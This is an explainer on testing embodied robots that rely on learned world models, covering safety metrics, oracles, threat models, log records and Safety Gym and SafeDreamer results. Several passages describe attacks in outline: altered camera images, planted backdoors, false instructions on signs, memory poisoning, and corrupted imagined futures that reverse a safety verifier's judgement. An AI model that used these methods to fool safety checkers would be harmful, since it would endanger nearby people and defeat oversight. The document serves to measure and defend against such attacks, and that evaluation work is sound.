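# Measuring the safety and attack robustness of robots that act on learned world models

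## The systems under test and what has to be measured

An embodied agent, such as a robot arm, a delivery robot or a self-driving car, senses and acts in a physical or simulated environment. Some embodied agents contain a world model, which is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change under a given action. Engineers train the world model on recorded experience (video, sensor logs and the accompanying motor commands), and the agent uses its predictions to help choose actions. A collision can therefore result from a wrong prediction or from the rest of the system misusing a correct one. Testing whether the agent is safe, and whether it stays safe when somebody tampers with it, requires examining both the predictions and how the rest of the system uses them.

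The idea of a world model predates modern machine learning. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to cognitive science and control theory, where an internal model let a planner work out the consequences of an action before taking it. The paper's definition requires a model's predicted future to change correctly when the action changes. A video generator that only produces a plausible next ten seconds of a street does not meet this definition. If it predicts the same street whether a car brakes or swerves, it can't help the car choose between them.

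Some papers define world models more broadly, to include vision-language-action models, which map camera images and an instruction straight to motor commands without exposing any prediction in between. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats them as implicit world models, and *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists several of them as world models for control. The distinction matters for testing because testers cannot score predictions that a system does not expose.

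### States, observations and predictions

The state $s_t$ is the real arrangement of things at time $t$, including where every person stands. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, and takes an action $a_t$, after which the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. At each step, the reward $r_t$ measures progress on the task, and the cost $c_t$ counts or weighs violations, which are events that break a safety condition written down before the test. The cost is separate from the reward so that progress on the task cannot offset a collision.

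Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, use these symbols and add $z_t$, the agent's internal estimate of the state, which it builds from everything it has observed and done so far. The world model takes that estimate together with a candidate action and returns a predicted next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, often with a predicted reward and cost. In simplified form it is a probability distribution with learned parameters $\theta$:

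$$p_\theta(\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_t, \hat{c}_t \mid z_t, a_t)$$

To predict further ahead, the model takes its last prediction and the next action as input, and repeats this up to some horizon. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. An error in an early step carries into the input of every later step.

The gap between $s_t$ and $z_t$ matters for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For example, if boxes arrive equally fast whether or not somebody is standing behind a rack, training a model mainly to predict deliveries does little to make it distinguish the two cases.

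World models come in several forms, and each gives a tester something different to inspect. Latent models, such as Dreamer, compress observations into a compact list of numbers and predict how that list will change. Those numbers are hard to interpret, so a tester may not see that the compression has dropped a hazard. Video models predict future camera frames, which are easy to inspect but can look realistic even when the physics is wrong. World-action models, such as DreamZero, generate the future and the robot's actions together, but the two can stop matching. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that makes such a model issue wrong commands while it keeps generating normal-looking futures.

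### Three ways to use a world model

The most direct use of a world model is planning at run time. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test platform around a planning loop. The agent proposes several plans, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and a scoring function rates the predicted outcomes. The agent carries out the best plan, observes what really happened and starts again. In the navigation task, where the agent must reach the spot from which a given photograph was taken, it executes only the first segment of the chosen plan before planning again.

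The loop raised the agent's success rate. With a vision-language model proposing the plans, the agent reached the goal in 35.4% of episodes without a world model and in 40.3% with the better of the world models. With a crude rule-based proposer, the rate rose from 2.1% to 22.9%. Zhang and colleagues scored this task by success and path length, though, so these figures don't measure how often the agent bumped into something on the way. A planner that picks the highest predicted score out of many candidates also tends to pick plans about which the model is too optimistic, and searching more candidates gives it more chances to find such a plan. Wang and colleagues call this model exploitation.

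A world model can also be used to train a policy, the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. Dreamer learns its policy from imagined rollouts, and its successor DayDreamer applied the same method to physical robots. SafeDreamer adds predicted safety cost to the imagined experience. After training, the policy may run without the model, but it can still retain the model's errors. If the model underestimated braking distances, the deployed robot will brake late, and its logs will contain no faulty prediction to explain why, so the tester has to examine the model used in training.

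The remaining use is evaluating or checking behaviour, where the model simulates what a policy would do but issues no commands. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted a video model to simulate a two-armed robot's surroundings. Each simulated episode started from the real first frame of the robot's four cameras, the policy acted inside the generated video for eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the system ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The team also edited hazards into the scenes to look for unsafe behaviour, a test that would be dangerous with real knives and bystanders, and reproduced examples of what they found on the physical robot.

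How far such a simulator can be trusted depends heavily on the model. In *ProWorld* (2026), another system of this kind, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.95 across 12 pairs of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. But a simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. The Veo system's estimates were too low, while ProWorld's were too high for weak policies. The line fitted to ProWorld's results implied a simulated success rate of about 18% for a policy with no real successes, which fell to about 11% after recordings of failures were added to the training data.

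A checking model can also run on the robot during operation, as a safety checker that approves or blocks planned actions based on their predicted outcomes. An attacker may find it easier to fool this checker than the policy. The checker's approval is also weaker evidence of safety if it relies on the same camera and state estimate as the planner, because one error can then mislead both.

One network can have more than one of these roles. Hou and colleagues describe Cosmos Policy, which can either output actions directly or use its own predictions to rank candidate plans. Testing it in one mode provides little evidence about how it behaves in the other.

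### How success, safety and accuracy come apart

Suppose a robot is carrying a box down an aisle and a worker crouches behind a pallet. The robot saw her a few seconds ago, but its state estimate no longer includes her. The world model predicts that the straight route is clear. The planner compares that route with a longer detour, predicts no collision on either, and chooses the shorter one. The worker stands up and the robot hits her.

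Wang and colleagues give a similar example, with an obstacle out of sight, and describe the general pattern as a chain in which some source of error changes the state estimate, which changes the predictions, the estimated cost, the ranking of the plans, the action and finally the outcome. The outcome then enters the data the system may learn from. The chain is the same if an attacker causes the first error, for example by altering the camera image so that the state estimate omits a worker in plain view. The first error can also occur later in the chain. If someone has corrupted the cost estimate, the model may predict the collision correctly, but the planner will still choose the plan that leads to it.

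A success rate counts the run as a success even if the robot clips the worker's arm on the way to delivering the box. If she stays down, the run also counts as free of violations, although the robot made the same mistake. The model's average prediction error may be low too, because it placed the racks, the floor and the pallet correctly, and missing one person barely changes an average over the whole scene. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a car turning left across traffic. An empty crossing may be the most likely future, but whether the car accelerates should still depend on the unlikely case of a pedestrian behind the parked van.

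A robot can complete its task and still act unsafely, and *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. It added safety conditions, such as limits on contact force, to existing simulated tasks for robot arms without changing the tasks themselves. Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop runs but broke a safety condition in 18–28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one condition. Ranking the policies by safety also gave a different order from ranking them by success. One policy's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than another's, but its safety rate was lower (72.0% against 77.4%).

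In this study, a success rate above 90% did not show whether the arm had behaved safely, and the same limitation applies to a warehouse robot. The study's numbers do not apply to one, because the scenes contained no people, the study did not test world-model planning, and some of the conditions are strict (pushing a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm breaks one).

The evidence on prediction is harder to interpret because much of it concerns how good the video looks. Zhang and colleagues found that visual quality alone did not guarantee task success, and that controllability (how faithfully the predicted future follows the commanded action) mattered more. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) reports that commercial video generators with the best visual quality did badly on physical dynamics. These results show that a picture-quality score is a poor substitute for measuring how accurately a model predicts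 the state, but they don't show that accurate state prediction is useless to a robot.

### Seven families of measures

An evaluator needs more than one measure. In a July 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues sort the candidates into seven families, most of them borrowed from fields that developed separately.

| Family | What it records | Tradition it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility | Success, reward, completion time, progress towards the goal | Benchmarks for robot manipulation, embodied agents and safe reinforcement learning |
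| Safety violation | Accumulated cost, collisions, forbidden contact, unsafe distance, broken rules | Safe reinforcement learning and driving-safety evaluation |
| Attack success | How often an attack forces a chosen action, hijacks a trajectory or gets an unsafe rollout accepted | Security studies of vision-language-action models, backdoors and trajectory prediction |
| Prediction quality | Error in the next state, drift of the rollout away from reality, breaches of physical law | Evaluation of world models and video models |
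| Predictive safety | Actions predicted safe that turn out unsafe, dangerous actions the checker stops, errors in stated confidence | Evaluation of safety checkers, and research on calibration |
| Stealth and persistence | How hard an attack is to detect, how rare its trigger is, how long its effects last | Research on backdoors, delayed action attacks and memory poisoning |
| Defence cost | Needless blocks, time to recover, extra computation, lost task performance | Runtime shields, safety filters and guardrails |

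In the table, a backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the moves that a model gives a 5% risk of collision should end in a collision.

Predictive safety is the family of measures most specific to this kind of system. In the aisle example, task utility covers the delivery, safety violation covers the injury, and prediction quality covers the worker missing from the prediction. Predictive safety records that the system had declared the route safe before it set off. Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that measures how often a runtime safety checker makes this mistake, because doing so requires matched records of the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the real outcome. They also found none that measures the quality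 of a world model's predictions during an attack. A tester who wants either measurement will have to build part of the test.

The list is one preprint's proposal, not a standard, and some of its families overlap. Liu and colleagues put "unsafe rollout acceptance" under attack success, although it is very close to the false safe approvals under predictive safety. Lost task performance is a defence cost, but computing it means comparing two measurements of task utility. An evaluator who adds up the seven families as if they were independent would count some failures twice. Liu and colleagues also say a secure system must protect trajectory ranking, the ordering of safe and dangerous plans, but no family is devoted to how well the planner ranks plans when nobody is attacking.

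Wang and colleagues instead sort evidence by how far along the chain it lies: the model's predictions, the planner's choices, the robot's executed behaviour, and its operation over time and across updates. This makes planning a separate category and makes it harder to present accurate predictions as proof of safe driving. It is less convenient for testing attacks, where the evaluator wants to track the attacker's success and the defender's expenses. They too present their detailed protocols as recommendations, not established standards. The seven families are the more practical checklist here, provided that the evaluator also records which plan the robot chose and which it rejected.

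### An invented warehouse test

The following hypothetical test, with invented numbers, applies all these measures to one robot to make it easier to see whether they agree. A mobile robot carries boxes through a warehouse that it shares with people. It uses a world model to predict the outcomes of several possible routes, then drives the one that scores best. Its safety condition is to stay at least 0.5 m from everyone. Coming closer is a violation, even if the robot touches no one and delivers the box.

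In this invented example, the evaluators prepare 400 starting situations, each with its own arrangement of racks, boxes and people. They run each situation twice, once clean (with no interference) and once under attack, for a total of 800 runs. All the tests are closed loop, meaning the robot's actions change what it observes next. For example, if the robot swerves early, it sees a different aisle from then on.

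Running each situation twice, once with the attack and once without, helps testers avoid blaming the attack for violations that also occur without it. Some of the 400 situations are hard, with a person close to the only sensible route, and the robot may violate the 0.5 m rule there even when there is no attacker. The pairing shows which situations went wrong in both runs and which went wrong only under attack. Chance still affects the results because people move and sensors are noisy, so the two runs of one situation could differ for reasons unrelated to the attacker. The comparison is therefore more informative across all 400 pairs than for any single pair.

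Evaluators can measure task utility and safety violations directly from the 800 runs, and attack success once they have written down what the attack was meant to achieve. To measure prediction quality and predictive safety, they must also save what the model predicted before each move, because a video of the robot passing someone at 0.3 m doesn't show whether the predicted distance was 0.3 m or 3 m. Measuring persistence requires further runs after the attack has stopped. Measuring how much a defence impairs the robot requires runs with the defence switched on, including runs without an attack, where the defence can only make performance worse.

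## Stating the claim, the threat and the records to keep

Before the first run, the evaluator has to settle which claim to test, which source to use as ground truth, what the attacker may do and what to log. An evaluator who finishes all 800 runs of the invented warehouse test before defining a successful attack can pick the definition that makes the robot look best.

### A claim that the test can refute

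No number of runs can establish that a robot is simply "safe". Wang and colleagues treat an evaluation as a check on one specified claim. Their example is the claim that a model's forecasts of pedestrians' positions are calibrated over three seconds on urban routes held out for testing. Even if that is true, the planner may steer too close to a pedestrian, and the result does not measure the collision rate of a car on the road.

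The claim for the invented warehouse robot could be that it comes within 0.5 m of a person in at most 8 of 400 clean runs, and in at most 20 of 400 runs when an attacker alters its camera images within a stated limit. Both counts apply to runs in a simulator of this warehouse with the tested software versions. A higher count in either set of runs would refute the claim.

The claim also rests on assumptions that the runs don't test. Ma and colleagues argue that safety conclusions depend on assumptions about dynamics, state estimation and operating conditions. If the simulator assumes dry concrete and the warehouse later paints its floor, braking distances change and the old result no longer applies. If the assumption is written down, the operator can check whether it still holds.

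Passing someone at 0.49 m at walking pace and hitting them at full speed both violate the 0.5 m rule, so the evaluator should also record the speed, the closest distance and any contact. Otherwise, a change that removes many near passes but adds a few serious collisions would look like an improvement. The evaluator must also define what counts as one event. If a robot trails a worker at 0.4 m for ten seconds, counting events gives one violation, while counting readings taken ten times a second gives a hundred.

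The limits of 8 and 20 have to be in place before anyone sees the results. Wang and colleagues recommend this for comparing software releases, but the reason applies to any test: an evaluator who has already seen 11 violations will find it easy to argue that 12 is acceptable. (Whether a count below the limit is convincing also depends on its confidence interval, because 400 runs are only a sample.)

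### Choosing the oracle

The oracle is the source used to determine what really happened or would have happened. Every oracle is incomplete. The table compares the main types, largely following Wang and colleagues.

| Oracle | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments, such as position trackers and force sensors | Distances, speeds and forces in real runs | People's intentions, delayed damage, hazards too rare to occur in the test, and the result of any action the robot did not take |
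| Simulator | Exact positions, and replays of actions the robot did not take | Whatever its builders left out, such as sensor faults or the way people react |
| Formal rule | The same verdict every time on the same data | Harms outside the rule's wording, and errors in the data the rule receives |
| Human judge | Context, such as whether a manoeuvre was reckless | Consistency, since judges disagree and bring their own assumptions |
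| Learned judge | Large numbers of recordings | Cases where it makes the same mistakes as the system under test |

A robot that races past someone at 0.6 m obeys the 0.5 m rule, so much depends on how a rule is worded. The data a rule relies on can be just as limiting. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests whether household agents act safely, using rules that cover 41 causes of hazards. Its simulator describes the scene in structured text to separate reasoning errors from perception errors, so an agent could do well on the test and still miss a knife in a camera image.

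Human judgement has a different weakness. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) scores monitors for driving models against people's labels of safe and unsafe trajectories, but only on a subset of cases it treats as reliable. This gives cleaner scores, but the excluded cases may be the ambiguous ones where a monitor would be most useful.

Combining oracles helps only if their errors differ. If engineers train the world model in the simulator they later use to judge it, both may wrongly represent people as always walking at a steady pace, and the test won't reveal the mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how often several oracles agree and whether the conclusion changes when one oracle replaces another. In the warehouse test, people could review recordings of some runs that passed the distance rule.

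### Choosing the denominator

A count of violations means little without the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which violations could have occurred. Evaluators can divide the count by runs, distance, operating hours or encounters with people, and the resulting rates measure different things. If nobody was near any route in half of the warehouse situations, including those runs would roughly halve the violation rate, but the robot would be no safer around people.

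The choice can even reverse a result. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on simulated household tasks, with and without a guardrail that predicted the consequences of planned actions and blocked risky ones. For some runs, the benchmark's checks were inconclusive about whether the agent had completed the task safely. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, the guardrail raised the rate of safe success from 29.44% to 31.62% of the runs with conclusive checks, but lowered it from 27.50% to 26.00% of all runs.

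Both calculations use the same count of confirmed safe successes. Dividing one rate by the other shows that the checks could decide about 93% of runs without the guardrail but only about 82% with it. The apparent gain therefore came from the smaller denominator. Reporting both rates and the number of undecided runs would show this.

Runs that end with neither a violation nor a completed task need their own category. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which tests safety filters that rely on faulty world models, counts success, failure and incompletion separately. Without the incompletion category, a robot that stops in the aisle and never moves again would count only as free of violations.

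### Declaring the attacker

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. A test robot that withstands an attacker with one attempt and no knowledge of its software may still fail against one with a copy of its world model and a day of computing time.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of such a statement. The benchmark attacks four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control tasks. The attacker can see all the model's parameters and internal states but can change only the camera image, not the physics, the reward or the model itself. The perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed to the input, is a fixed amount per pixel. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker gets ten attempts to improve each altered image.

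The threat model should also specify where the attack enters. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places the entry at the earliest point where the attacker directly makes information untrustworthy, and records the method, the path through the system and the final effect separately. Suppose an attacker puts up a sign with a false instruction, which the camera reads correctly but the robot wrongly treats as a command. This attack enters through the physical scene. If the attacker alters the pixels instead, the attack enters through the sensor. Both attacks could send the robot to the same wrong place, but a defence that cleans up camera images would not protect against the sign.

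### The four-step protocol

In their July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues proposed a protocol that starts with declaring the attack's entry point and target. Possible entry points include the training data, the state estimate, the imagined future and the robot's long-term memory. Possible targets include the accuracy of the state estimate, the realism of the predicted dynamics and the ranking of plans. In the invented warehouse example, the attacker enters through the camera and targets the state estimate, so that the robot loses track of a person. Stating this prevents readers from treating the result as evidence about poisoned training data.

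Next, the evaluator logs the predicted rollout, the safety decision and the executed trajectory together for every attacked run. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) corrupted the futures imagined by a world-action model enough to reverse the judgement of a verifier that relied on them. The robot's reactive policy still maintained its task performance, but the attack caused a task failure when a planner used the imagined futures to choose actions. A log of task outcomes alone would have shown no effect in the first setting and would not have explained the failure in the second.

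The protocol then calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the robot's defence, and for attacks that depend on the robot's state. An altered image might work only from a certain angle, in dim light or when the model is already uncertain. Liu and colleagues advise searching across such conditions for the damaging ones instead of averaging over them. But an evaluator needs both results, clearly labelled, because a search gives the worst case found within a computing limit, while an average over situations chosen in advance gives a rate that can be compared with the clean result. The evaluator also needs to apply the same search effort to each version of the robot.

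Finally, the evaluators keep measuring after the attack stops and record how long detection and recovery take. One condition in ARB4WM alters only the first half of an episode, which can show whether the damage persists in the agent's internal memory. It can't show whether damage persists through saved experience or retraining, because the attack doesn't change the model. In the warehouse test, the evaluators must not reset the robot's memory before the runs that follow the attack, since a reset could erase the effect they want to measure.

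Liu and colleagues say the protocol needs no infrastructure beyond existing benchmarks and mainly changes what researchers log. That seems optimistic, because some systems expose no rollouts to log, and they found no reusable test for several kinds of attack on training and feedback in the same survey.

### The benchmark card and its four conditions

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 survey proposes recording these decisions on a benchmark card. It also recommends reporting results separately for four conditions: normal operation, natural shift (such as new lighting or a different floor), rare hazards, and a declared attacker. Pooling them would produce a violation rate that depends mostly on how many runs of each kind the evaluator chose. Attack results need particular care because a 10% success rate does not measure how often anyone will attempt the attack.

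Here is a short card for the invented warehouse test. All of its figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Numbered versions of the robot's controller, world model, planner and safety checker |
| Role of the world model | Predicts the outcome of each candidate route. The checker approves a route if the predicted distance to every person stays at or above 0.5 m |
| Hazard | Any approach closer than 0.5 m to a person, with closest distance, speed and contact recorded |
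| Oracle | The distance rule applied to the simulator's true positions. Leaves out wheel slip and real people's reactions |
| Exposure | 400 starting situations, each run once clean and once attacked. Operating hours and encounters also recorded |
| Conditions | Normal operation and rare hazards, labelled for each situation, plus the declared attacker. No test of natural shift |
| Attacker | Sees the model's internals. Changes only camera images, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, with ten attempts per image |
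| Attack aim | Make the robot come within 0.5 m of a person. Report the rate over all attacked runs and over those whose clean partner had no violation |
| Data overlap | None of the 400 layouts appears in the training data |
| Stopping rule | All 800 runs count, including those that time out. Random seeds saved |
| Acceptance limits | At least 360 clean deliveries, at most 8 clean runs with a violation and at most 20 attacked runs with a violation |

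The conditions entry shows no runs under natural shift, so the test can't support a claim about the same robot in a warehouse with different lighting, however well the robot does in the other conditions. The labels for rare hazards also matter, because if the evaluators deliberately included many situations with a person near the only sensible route, the violation rate over all 400 clean runs would overstate the rate in ordinary work.

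### What one log record contains

The card describes the whole test, but the later measurements depend on records of individual decisions. The next table shows one such record from an attacked run, again with invented values.

| Field | Value | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Situation and condition | Situation 217, attacked | Pairing the run with its clean partner |
| Time and software versions | 14.2 s, version numbers | Measuring delays, or attributing a change to an update |
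| Camera image before and after alteration | Two saved images | Checking that the attacker kept to the budget |
| State estimate | No person in the aisle | Separating a lost person from a bad forecast |
| Candidate routes and predicted distances | Route A 1.4 m, route B 2.1 m | Measuring prediction error or checking how the planner ranked routes |
| Predicted chance of a violation | 1% on route A | Measuring calibration |
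| Checker's decision | Route A approved | Counting false safe approvals |
| Command sent | Route A at 1.2 m/s | Separating a bad plan from bad execution |
| What happened | Closest distance 0.3 m, no contact | Counting violations and comparing predictions with reality |
| Intervention and recovery | None | Measuring how quickly the system recovers |

This record contains a false safe approval, which means the checker approved a planned action that turned out to be unsafe. The state estimate suggests that the robot had probably lost track of the person before it predicted anything. If the log held only the final distance, the evaluator would know about the violation but not whether the state estimate, the prediction, the planner or the motors had failed.

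Blocked actions are harder to assess because they were never carried out. To learn whether a block was unnecessary, evaluators must restore the simulator to the moment of the decision and run the blocked action. They can compare rejected candidate plans with the chosen one in the same way. On a physical robot, such replays may be dangerous, and the people nearby won't repeat their movements exactly, so evaluators can count the blocks in a log of real runs but can rarely tell how many were unnecessary.

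The selection of cases also limits what a complete log can show. *Drive the Thoughts* has a challenge set with no safe cases, and on that set it reports only how many alarms each monitor raised. Precision would mean little on such a set, because no alarm could be false, even from a monitor that raised one every time.

### What existing benchmarks supply

Most benchmarks supply either the outcomes or the predictions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks. Of these, 113 score how well a system completes tasks in a closed loop, and 43 score predictions without executing any actions. Only four turn predictions into executed actions and score the result, and this kind of scoring does not require a record of what a safety checker decided.

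Liu and colleagues surveyed security specifically and found no standard test of a world model's predictions under attack, or of how often a runtime safety checker approves actions that turn out to be unsafe. Existing resources do provide scenes, tasks and definitions of cost. For example, SafeBench contains 2,352 driving scenarios with risk measures, and Safety-Gymnasium records safety costs separately from reward.

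ARB4WM, which appeared a month before the survey, partly qualifies the finding about predictions. It is reusable, and it records how attacks affect the agent's internal state and the consistency of its learned dynamics. But its headline scores are task returns and success rates under attack. It does not score predicted futures against what actually happened or count safety violations. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, November 2026) tests attacks and a training-based defence on four families of world models. It broadens the evidence that such models are vulnerable, but it studies particular attacks and a defence, and the field still lacks an agreed test for comparing predictions under attack.

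Zhao and colleagues come closest to filling the gap on safety checkers. Besides running the guardrail, they compared seven models' risk forecasts with the recorded outcomes of actions, including household tasks, and found that a model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many risks. However, the forecasts came from language models assessing recorded action steps, and nobody was attacking the system. *When World Models Lie* tests filters with faulty world models, but its three measures count the outcomes of whole episodes, so they do not give the share of approvals that were wrong.

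Other recent benchmarks test whether a model recognises danger. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 based on longer sequences. The best reference model, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions on 56.1% of the single-moment tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. These scores measure safety judgement, but a model that judges every described hazard correctly could still approve a dangerous route because its world model failed to predict that a person would be there.

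An evaluator of the hypothetical warehouse robot could therefore use ARB4WM's threat model format and attack schedule, and take cost definitions from safe reinforcement learning. The evaluator would still need custom logging to record each predicted distance with the checker's decision and the measured outcome, and to replay the routes that the checker blocked.

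## Measuring task success and safety violations

An evaluator can count successes and violations from logged outcomes, without the robot's predictions. It is harder to reduce thousands of moments to a few numbers that still distinguish a robot that often passes too close to people from one that has rare but severe collisions with them. The usual notation comes from safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety limits.

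### Reward under a limit on cost

An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and the agent collects reward and cost at every step of it. The summed reward is called the return and the summed cost is the episode cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym, and they judge a policy $\pi$ by how well it solves this problem:

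$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, and $d$ is a limit that a person chooses. If $d$ is 25, a policy with an average episode cost of 26 is unacceptable, however much reward it earns.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance how safe a given penalty will make the agent. The agent learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Ray and colleagues also argue that below a certain level, reducing violations further usually doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A designer can set a limit at that level, but a penalty keeps pushing the agent to reduce violations even after reaching it.

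Critics of this approach reply that somebody still has to write the cost function, so the problem of specifying safety has only moved. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach a cost function by example, just as they can a reward, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling one product. This is a reasonable defence of the training method, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose cost function omits a hazard. In one version of Safety Gym's navigation task, for example, the scene includes a fragile vase but hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so an agent could knock it over in every episode and still have a recorded cost of zero.

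By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to every step in which the agent does something unsafe and 0 to every other step. A long stay just inside a forbidden circle therefore adds more to the episode's total cost than a brief, hard collision, so the total reflects how long the agent was unsafe more than how much harm it did.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended the suite with tasks solved from camera images alone, tasks for several robots at once, and new kinds of cost. In one task for a pair of robot hands, the agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which a certain finger joint bends more than 10° in either direction. A cost of 5 in that task has little in common with a cost of 5 for hitting moving obstacles, so averages across tasks are hard to interpret as a measure of danger.

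*Safety-Gymnasium* also states the problem in a discounted form, which multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Discounting helps learning algorithms, but it gives too little weight to late collisions in an evaluation. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same collision at the start, even though it would injure a worker just as badly. Ray and colleagues use undiscounted sums for their evaluation, and an evaluator of the warehouse robot should do the same.

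### Cost during training

Safety Gym's protocol calls for the cost rate as well as return and episode cost. The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps. A reinforcement-learning agent learns partly by trying actions that fail, so even a flawless final policy may have caused a thousand collisions during training. When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* in 2019, it gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

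The importance of the cost rate depends on where the robot learns. Collisions in a simulator harm nobody, and an evaluator can reasonably leave the rate out when testing a robot that has finished training. It becomes important again if the robot keeps learning on the warehouse floor. A world model reduces real trial and error by letting the robot practise in imagined rollouts, but somebody still has to collect the experience that trains the model.

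With episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode, training episodes stayed within the limit on average if the cost rate was at most 0.025. Ray and colleagues admit that the measure has flaws. A training run that swings between safe and very dangerous behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can lower the rate by averaging early violations over more steps. Suppose an agent commits 10,000 violations in its first million steps and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.01 if training stops there and 0.001 if it continues to ten million. Papers should therefore report the total number of violations and the length of training alongside the rate.

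The results from Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments show why the three numbers should be reported separately. The table gives each number as a fraction of PPO's score. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that received no information about costs. Their Lagrangian versions add a penalty that adapts during training to enforce the limit, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation) recalculates its penalty at every update.

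| Algorithm | Return | Episode cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of the excess cost but lost 76% of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also more than half of the excess cost. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, any agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that respects it, so CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods even though its return was more than twice theirs. Neither Lagrangian method outranks the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

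The middle column counts only cost above the limit. A run that stays below the limit scores zero, so it can't offset one that exceeds it, and an average of 0.018 means that at least one run exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues accept averages "within noise of zero", which is sensible for comparing algorithms but too loose for approving a particular robot.

### World-model agents under a cost limit

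These early baselines had no world model. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gave a Dreamer agent a world model that predicts cost as well as reward, and built several versions of the agent around it. One version searches for a plan at every step. It samples many sequences of actions and uses the world model to predict the reward and cost of each. It then scales the predicted cost up from the short planning horizon to a whole episode and checks it against the cost limit. If enough sequences are within the limit, it selects those with the highest reward among them. Otherwise, it selects the sequences with the lowest cost. It samples again around the selected sequences, repeats this process several times and carries out only the first action of the result.

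That search takes time, so another version uses imagined 15-step rollouts during training to teach a policy that acts without searching. On five tasks with only camera input, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent based on a world model, and its cost was 94.3% lower. Huang and colleagues describe the cost as nearly zero.

*SafeDreamer*'s "nearly zero" claim rests on few test episodes. The team trained each agent five times, and each evaluation averaged ten episodes of 1,000 steps. If an agent caused a serious collision in 1% of episodes, ten episodes would include no such collision about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$), and all fifty episodes across the five runs would include none about 60% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about rare accidents, though this does not undermine the paper's comparison of learning methods.

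A low cost also means little without the return beside it. In these tasks the agent starts in a safe place, and Huang and colleagues note that it could avoid all cost by standing still. Even so, some of the older algorithms did not reliably avoid all cost. A robot that stays safe by stopping does not complete its task, which becomes important when an evaluator tests defences.

In one comparison, a planner that used the real simulator as its model, and so made no errors about physics, still had trouble staying safe among dense or moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon and its lack of any estimate of safety violations beyond that horizon. The planner could predict the next few steps perfectly and still steer into a position from which a collision was hard to avoid. Accuracy about relevant details did seem to help, though. The size of the model's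 internal state and the training signal for reconstructing camera images both had a large effect on how far *SafeDreamer* could reduce violations.

These 2023 results come from simple simulated robots. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) applied a similar approach to driving. Like *SafeDreamer*, it builds on DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, and it uses bird's-eye images of the road as input. Its world model learns from a fixed set of recorded driving and estimates safety for each future it predicts. Because the agent doesn't explore while it learns, there is no cost rate to measure during training. The evaluator should instead check how many dangerous situations the recordings contain, since a model trained on few near-collisions has had little chance to learn how unsafe they are.

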